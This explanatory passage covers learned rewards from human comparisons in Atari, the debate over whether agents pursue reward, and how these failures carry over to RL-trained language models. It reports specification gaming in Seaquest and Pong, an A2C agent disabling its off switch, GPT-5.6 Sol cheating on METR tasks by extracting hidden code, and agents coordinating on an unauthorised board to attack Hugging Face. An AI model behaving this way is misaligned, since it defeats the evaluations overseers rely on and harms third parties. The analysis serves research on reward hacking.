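If the sums are 2 and 1, the probability is 73 per cent. The probability depends only on the difference between the sums, so the reward would fit the comparisons equally well if a constant were added to it for every picture. In a task with episodes of varying length, that constant could change the best policy, because a positive constant favours longer episodes and a negative one favours shorter ones. Ibarz and colleagues set the average reward to zero and hid the ends of episodes from the agent, which turned each game into one continuous task.

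Comparisons also contain little information about how much better one outcome is than another. An annotator who prefers 11 points to 10 gives the same answer as one who prefers 100 points to 10. The model can learn the difference only if other comparisons connect the 11-point and 100-point outcomes, so learning from comparisons has a milder form of the problem clipping causes.

In most experiments, a program with access to the true score replaced the annotator, which made it possible to run many tests and check the learned reward against the true one. The table gives average scores for agents that trained on all 6,800 comparisons. These agents also used some automatic comparisons, which ranked the expert's clips above the agent's early play.

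| Game | Expert demonstrations | Agent with learned reward | Agent with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

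With the learned reward, the agent beat the average demonstration in Breakout, Enduro and Pong. Even with about 1,000 comparisons, the method did better than pure imitation in seven of the nine games. Agents trained on the true reward had a large advantage, since the comparisons covered less than 1 per cent of what the agents trained on the learned reward did.

The learning algorithm also affected the results. Without demonstrations, the deep Q-network scored about 1,600 in Enduro, where the agents of Christiano and colleagues scored 0, and about 5,800 in Q\*bert, where those agents scored 13,000. The two studies used different numbers of comparisons, so the algorithm may not explain the whole difference.

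### Gaming a learned reward

In Seaquest, the player controls a submarine that shoots enemies and collects divers, whom it must bring to the surface. The Q-learning agent of Ibarz and colleagues never learned to resurface. Staying down eventually ended the game, but the penalty was small, and the agent more than made up for it by shooting enemies in the extra time. The reward model had also failed to learn from the comparisons how much more the divers were worth. This is specification gaming, in which an agent does well on the stated reward in a way its designers did not intend.

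The same algorithm found a different loophole when human annotators supplied the comparisons in Pong and Breakout. The annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so the agent could sometimes benefit from dropping the ball, because the restart gave it an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotators tried to help by marking down clips in which the player died, although the game's score does not penalise death, and the agent became passive. Between 5 and 10 per cent of the human comparisons were mistaken, which did particular harm in that game.

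Ibarz and colleagues then tested what happens without new comparisons. They froze the reward model from their best run in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. As training went on, the reward from the model rose dramatically while the game score collapsed.

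The learned rewards were weak on timing, and matched the true rewards better over long stretches of play than over short ones. Suppose collecting a key should earn 1 point, but the model instead gives 0.1 for each picture that shows the player beside the key. An agent that picks up the key after ten such pictures receives the right total, but one that stands there for 100 pictures receives 10 points. Annotators who saw clips only of the first agent would have had no chance to notice the error.

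When an agent tries an overrated action, the result usually corrects its estimate of the action's value, but not if a flawed reward model keeps giving that action a high reward. The Q-network's estimates may then accurately predict the learned reward while the agent plays the game badly, and more experience will not lower them.

In the original procedure, annotators compared clips of the agent's latest behaviour, so they could mark down an exploit once it became common. The game score still fell temporarily in some runs, especially when many comparisons were wrong, but the researchers found lasting exploitation only with frozen models. They took this as evidence that continued human feedback is effective in Atari games. Its effectiveness depends on whether annotators can recognise the exploit in a clip of under two seconds, which may be harder in other tasks.

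*Defining and characterizing reward gaming* (2022) uses formal analysis to reach the more pessimistic conclusion that a substitute for the true reward must meet demanding standards before it is safe to optimise. The paper therefore suggests using learned rewards to help train a policy, not as a specification to optimise. It adds that its strict definitions weaken this conclusion, and leaves open whether a flawed reward could be safe if the agent optimised it only to a limited extent.

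### Whether agents pursue reward itself

An agent can exploit a flawed reward without having reward as its goal. The Seaquest agent, for example, may only have learned to keep shooting. De Font Reaulx, in slides on reward in natural agents, distinguishes two roles that people expect reward to play, supplying the signals that update the agent and being what the agent tries to achieve. Alex Turner argues in a 2022 essay that in deep reinforcement learning, reward generally plays only the first role.

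Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. Suppose an operator presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. A reward optimiser would press the button itself if it could. According to Turner, training strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded actions, and in this robot those computations are about trash. The robot might later discover that the button causes its reward, but that alone would give it no reason to press the button.

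One objection is that training selects for agents that earn a lot of reward. Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in training, selecting for agents that earn reward also selects for agents that reach red objects.

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper on preferences, replied in the discussion of the essay that the reward and the task rarely coincide perfectly. He argued that if an agent understands the world well, doing whatever it expects to bring reward will tend to earn more than trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour the first policy over time. He did not think that limited exploration would lead an agent to learn the task instead, unless the reward matched the task perfectly in practice. The Atari experiments support his premise, since the learned rewards differed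 from the intended task in several games.

Another commenter, Wei Dai, suggested how the change could begin. An agent that receives its reward as an input might become curious about that number and consider whether to increase it. If a small change made the agent answer yes, it would earn more reward, so training would reinforce that change. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner had led to the essay, objected that training cannot reinforce an answer the agent never tries.

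Some participants preferred weaker versions of Turner's claim. Steve Byrnes would have written that an agent "won't necessarily" try to maximise reward. Daniel Filan expected agents to nearly maximise reward in states they easily reach during training, but not necessarily in others. Richard Ngo suggested distinguishing what the learning algorithm optimises from what the trained policy optimises, because "the agent's target" can mean either.

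### How the dispute applies to Q-learning

In 2023 Turner added a note restricting the essay to policy-gradient methods. Q-learning seems to fit his view less well, because a greedy agent takes the action with the highest estimated future reward. If that counts as pursuing reward, every greedy Q-learning agent pursues reward by construction.

A deep Q-network estimates the future reward for each action from the picture on the screen. It does not receive the reward as an input, and after training it cannot check whether an estimate is still accurate. In states unlike those in training, the largest estimate may have little to do with the reward available there.

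Christiano's argument also applies less directly to Q-learning, because gradient descent on a Q-network reduces the error in its estimates and does not directly increase reward. Turner made this point in his reply, saying that Christiano's description fits simple policy-gradient methods but not the deep Q-network. Training favours a change in the weights that would earn more reward only if the change also brings the estimates closer to their targets. This is why the agent with two doors earned little on many of its visits.

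If the trash robot were trained by Q-learning with a gamma of 0.99, putting trash away would earn 1 about every ten actions, for a return of about 10. Pressing the button would earn 1 on every action, for a return of 100. A robot that had a table of values and tried every action in every state often enough would learn to press the button. Turner accepts that the convergence theorems imply this, but he denies that they apply to real agents, because an agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself.

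An epsilon-greedy robot that can reach the button during training may press it by accident, whatever guided its earlier actions. The reward then enters the replay memory, and bootstrapping passes the higher value back to the states from which the robot can reach the button. Turner also argues that an intelligent agent would avoid the button to keep training from changing its aims. A standard deep Q-network does not calculate how training will change it, and even if it did, it would still take random actions. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach early in training.

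If the button was out of reach throughout training, the robot has no experience of pressing it. Its estimate for that action comes from weights trained on other experience, so it could be high or low. Knowing that the button would bring a return of 100 does not help predict whether the robot will press it.

### Moving the reward after training

The corridor with two exits shows the same thing in a case small enough to calculate. An agent with a gamma of 0.9 has fully learned that the bottom exit gives a reward of 1. Its developers then stop all updates and move the reward to the top exit.

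| State and action | Trained estimate | Optimal value after the move |
|---|---|---|
| s1, up | 0 | 1 |
| s1, down | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| s2, up | 0.73 | 0.9 |
| s2, down | 0.9 | 0.73 |
| s3, up | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| s3, down | 1 | 0 |

The greedy agent walks down from every cell and receives nothing, while the optimal policy is now to walk up. Anyone who assumed the agent was optimal for the current reward would predict all three choices wrongly. Someone using the old reward, the agent's estimates or a record of its past behaviour would predict them correctly, although the estimates would be wrong about the return. Given the new reward, a program that plans by value iteration would reverse all three choices without taking a step in the corridor.

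If the Q-learning agent keeps updating its table, the updates depend only on what it experiences. With a learning rate of 0.5, one unrewarded exit lowers the estimate for stepping down from s3 from 1 to 0.5. The estimate for stepping up from s3 is still 0.81, so in the next episode the agent turns back there, even though it has never received the reward at the top. Without exploration it will never find that reward, because the estimate for stepping up from s1 stays at 0, while the estimate for stepping down shrinks but always remains above 0.

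A network that received its recent actions and rewards as inputs could learn to follow the reward if the developers moved it many times during training. It would then try the other exit after a few failures, even with its weights frozen. Turner's distinction is harder to apply to such a network, because it has learned to respond to changes in the reward. The deep Q-network of 2015 received only the last four pictures. Without further updates, its greedy choices would stay the same if the developers moved the reward but didn't change what appears on the screen.

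## What carries over to language models trained by reinforcement learning

Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding agents. These models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Their training usually leaves out most of the deep Q-network's algorithm, so some of that agent's failures should not occur in them. Failures that come from the reward or from limited experience should recur.

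### Training on whole answers

*Select and Improve* (2026) describes the standard setup. Developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it to imitate example answers. They then repeat these steps:

1. Choose a prompt, such as a maths problem.
2. Let the model write several complete answers, drawing each token at random according to the model's own probabilities.
3. Score each answer, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
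4. Change the weights so that answers with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely.

For a prompt *x* with n answers *y*ᵢ, rewards Rᵢ and an average reward R̄, the change in the weights is roughly

$$\Delta w = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(R_i-\bar R)\,\nabla_w \log \pi_w(y_i\mid x)$$

where π_w(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the model gives that answer. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer has a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Every token in an answer gets the same weight, including any mistaken steps in an answer that came out right. GRPO, a widely used method of this kind, also rescales the rewards within each group. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, lists it among the methods that need no explicit value function. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) usually does train one.

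If all eight answers are wrong, every difference is 0 and the model learns nothing. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) compared versions of the same models that differed in how often they produced a target answer before this training. One version of Qwen3-8B started at 42.8 per cent. Two others started at 0 and never produced the target during training, and their results stayed flat. The deep Q-network failed at Montezuma's Revenge for much the same reason. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that in the worst case, improving much on the starting model may take exponentially many scored answers, whatever the training method.

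### The parts of Q-learning, one by one

In Q-learning's terms, a language model's state is the prompt plus the text so far, and its action is the next token. GRPO does not bootstrap, because it uses the score of a complete answer, which is an actual return. PPO can bootstrap through its value network, but usually with targets that combine many later rewards, as in TD(lambda). Training without a value network may still retain some information about value. Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, show that under simplifying assumptions, the update behaves on average as if it followed the gradient of a value function. They add that researchers have not sufficiently studied why these methods work so well.

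This training also does not use Q-learning's maximum, which would have to cover every possible next token. With 100,000 equally good tokens and the same noise that made the highest of ten estimates 1.54 too high, the highest would be about 4.4 too high. But rewarding the best of several answers still favours answers whose scores are too high by mistake. If a learned reward model scores eight equally good answers with that much noise, the top score is 1.42 too high on average, and training makes that answer more likely. Random errors cancel out over many prompts, but a consistent error, such as a preference for long answers, does not. Neither kind of error enters another target, so neither builds up from token to token.

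Reinforcement learning for language models mostly does without replay. In *Q-learning is not yet scalable* (2025), Seohong Park, a researcher at Berkeley, notes that the usual methods need fresh answers from the current model and can make only limited use of old ones. Collecting fresh answers is practical because generating text takes fewer resources than running a robot.

Language models can also learn from old data when developers have some machines write answers while others update the weights, because an answer may then come from a model several updates old. The program can correct for this with the ratio of each token's probability under the new model to its probability under the old one. These ratios multiply over a long answer, so if each of 1,000 tokens has become 1 per cent more likely, the whole answer has become about 21,000 times more likely. PPO and GRPO therefore commonly use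 a separate ratio for each token and limit its effect. Old answers make the learning off-policy and can distort the updates. Without bootstrapping, however, the deadly triad is still incomplete, because no value estimate is trained towards a target that depends on the estimate itself.

Many developers also keep a frozen copy of the model, which resembles the target network but has a different job. In the objective that *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) uses, the copy is the model as it was just after the imitation stage. The program subtracts a penalty from the reward as the current model's probabilities move away from the copy's. The target network supplies numbers for the current network to match, whereas this reference model holds the policy back. With a penalty of strength λ, the optimal policy is

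$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

Suppose the reference model exploits a flaw in the scorer in 1 per cent of its answers, and only those answers earn the reward of 1. The optimal policy exploits the flaw 7 per cent of the time at a λ of 0.5, and 99.6 per cent of the time at 0.1. If the reference model never exploits the flaw, neither does the optimal policy. Predicting behaviour by assuming optimality therefore requires knowing the reference model and λ as well as the reward.

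### Which failures to expect

The table follows from these differences and assumes training on whole answers without a value network.

| Failure | What causes it | Expected in language models? |
|---|---|---|
| Value estimates diverge | Bootstrapping with shared weights and off-policy data | No |
| Overestimates build up over many steps | A maximum inside the target | No |
| The agent ignores the cost of interruptions | Targets that assume free choice afterwards | No |
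| Rare successes stay undiscovered | Learning only from actions the agent tries | Yes |
| Specification gaming | A reward that differs from the intended task | Yes |
| Wrong behaviour in unfamiliar situations | Training data that fit several policies equally well | Yes |

Policy churn may carry over to language models, depending on how tokens are chosen. If a model samples its tokens, its behaviour changes smoothly as the weights change, as it does for an agent with Boltzmann exploration. But if a user always takes the most likely token, a tiny update can change one token, and the model then continues from different text.

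Losing Q-learning's indifference to interruption may be a disadvantage. When a method learns from total rewards, an interruption that lowers the total affects what it learns. A2C, for example, learned to press the button that disabled its off switch. If operators stop a language-model agent during training and score the unfinished task as 0, the update makes whatever led to the interruption less likely. This matters more if the agent can affect the chance of an interruption.

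### Why value-based learning has not taken over

Q-learning can reuse old experience, which should be a large advantage where data are hard to collect. But Park argues in his essay that it does not yet scale to problems that need more than about 100 meaningful decisions. He observes that the best-known successes of reinforcement learning, from the Go program AlphaGo to language models, did not rely on one-step temporal-difference learning, and he asks readers for counterexamples. He attributes this limit to errors in bootstrapped targets accumulating over the horizon, the number of steps to the end of the task.

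Park, Frans and colleagues tested this in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025), using a simulated combination lock made of a row of 256 to 4,096 states. In each state, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal. They trained an ordinary deep Q-network, which used one actual reward in each target, and another that used 64. Both learned from fixed datasets that covered the whole task, so neither had to explore.

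The ordinary network's performance fell faster than the other network's as the lock got longer. The two networks had similar temporal-difference errors, but the ordinary network's estimates were much further from the true values, especially in states far from the goal. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target updates helped little or not at all.

If every bootstrapped target adds an error of 0.01, the errors total about 41 over 4,096 steps. With 64 rewards in each target, the value passes through only 64 targets, and the total is 0.64. In the first state, the right action is worth only 1 more than the wrong one, because a mistake there loses a single step. An error of 41 can therefore reverse their order unless the errors for the two actions nearly cancel. Each estimate may still agree closely with the next one, so a small temporal-difference error is weak evidence that the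 values are accurate.

Park and colleagues then gave four standard offline methods up to a billion transitions, a thousand times the usual amount, on four difficult simulated robot tasks. None solved all four, and all failed completely at rearranging eight cubes. Making the networks up to 35 times larger did not fix this. Using several actual rewards in each target helped on many tasks. The only method with more than trivial success on all four also divided each task into intermediate goals, and it still did not master them all.

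Bootstrapping cannot explain all of these failures, because one of the four standard methods only imitates the data and another learns values without temporal differences. Park and colleagues also blame the difficulty of fitting a single policy to distant goals, and they made progress on the cubes only by dividing up the policy. But *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies cases in which shortening the horizon is unsafe in principle, no matter how sophisticated the algorithm is.

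Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, reach a more encouraging result on a different question. They asked whether small training runs can predict how much data and computation a larger run will need to reach a given score. The main setting is σ, the number of updates per new transition. The amount of data needed to reach a score J follows

$$D_J(\sigma) \approx D_J^{\min} + \left(\frac{\beta_J}{\sigma}\right)^{\alpha_J}$$

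The constants come from fitting the curve to small runs. In an invented example, the minimum is 100,000 transitions, β is 200,000 and α is 1. Training then requires 300,000 transitions at one update per transition, 200,000 at two and 150,000 at four. The total number of updates rises from 300,000 to 400,000 and then 600,000, so the developer uses less data but more computation.

The formula predicted how much data was needed at values of σ outside the range used to fit it. Rybkin and colleagues tested three algorithms on simulated control tasks and kept network size constant. Sergey Levine and Aviral Kumar co-wrote both papers, and the results are compatible, because a developer may be able to forecast how much data an agent needs to reach a score on a walking task even if no practical amount of data would solve the eight-cube task. A forecast of the score also does not show which policy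 the agent will use to reach it.

### Q-learning for language models

Q-learning is awkward to apply to a language model because the model outputs next-token probabilities, which add up to 1, rather than estimates of future reward. Q-SFT, one of the methods in the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, changes the imitation stage so that the token probabilities encode action values. Developers can then move from text prediction to value learning without adding a new kind of output. According to the survey, studies of value-based methods report better use of data, more stable training and, under mild assumptions, proofs of convergence. These advantages answer Park's objection only if they persist on long tasks.

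*VIMPO* (2026) brings back the Bellman equation without a separate value network. It derives values from the policy's own probabilities and requires them to be consistent from one token to the next. The value at the start is the average reward of a group of sampled answers, and the value after the last token is 0. The method can therefore give different tokens different credit, whereas GRPO gives the whole answer a single score. Fixing the values at both ends should also limit how far the values in between can drift, though this is an inference from the design, not a measured result.

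### High scores without the intended work

Specification gaming depends on the reward and not on Q-learning, so language models should be prone to it too. In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a test of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, meant to measure the model's 50 per cent time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) defines this as the estimated time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

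METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the evaluation or uses forbidden strategies to improve its result. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, and the estimate depends heavily on how one counts those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon in hours | 95% interval |
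|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Leave out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as successes | over 270 | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's abilities. They do show that passing the scorer often did not mean the model had done the intended work, particularly on long tasks, but they do not explain why it cheated. METR makes no claim about how training produced the behaviour, and it believes that prompts and the wording of tasks also affect how often models cheat. It adds that a large drop in visible misbehaviour in a future model could be a reason for more concern, because the model might have learned to avoid detection.

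The following month, OpenAI was testing AI agents on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym when some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published in August, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR judged that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the scorer worked, more than stealing answers.

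That judgement rests partly on the agents' written reasoning. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer, but 89 also expressed interest in solutions or records of earlier attempts. AI systems assigned these labels, and METR did not have time to check them carefully. The agents were also a selected group, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands and METR studied those that found the message board.

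Knowing how the real scorer worked would not have been enough to predict the attack. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to generate the code that each task required as proof of success. According to METR, they could have got a perfect score by submitting it. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the code, so they spent days trying to fool a check that OpenAI was not running. Anyone who assumed that the agents would maximise their actual scores would have expected them to submit the code early. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, though many of these thought the scorer would reject them anyway. These observations do not show whether the agents had reward as a goal.

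METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how training had produced this behaviour. METR did identify the tasks as a contributing factor, since ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way. An agent given one of these programs can pass only in an unintended way. One researcher also mentioned that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why the agents followed one another's requests.

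Flawed scorers may also have rewarded similar cheating during training, but neither METR report tests this. Developers could test it by training copies of one model with and without exploitable scorers, then giving all the copies the same new tasks, including some impossible ones. If only the copies trained with exploitable scorers cheated more than the starting model, that would be good evidence that the rewards caused it.
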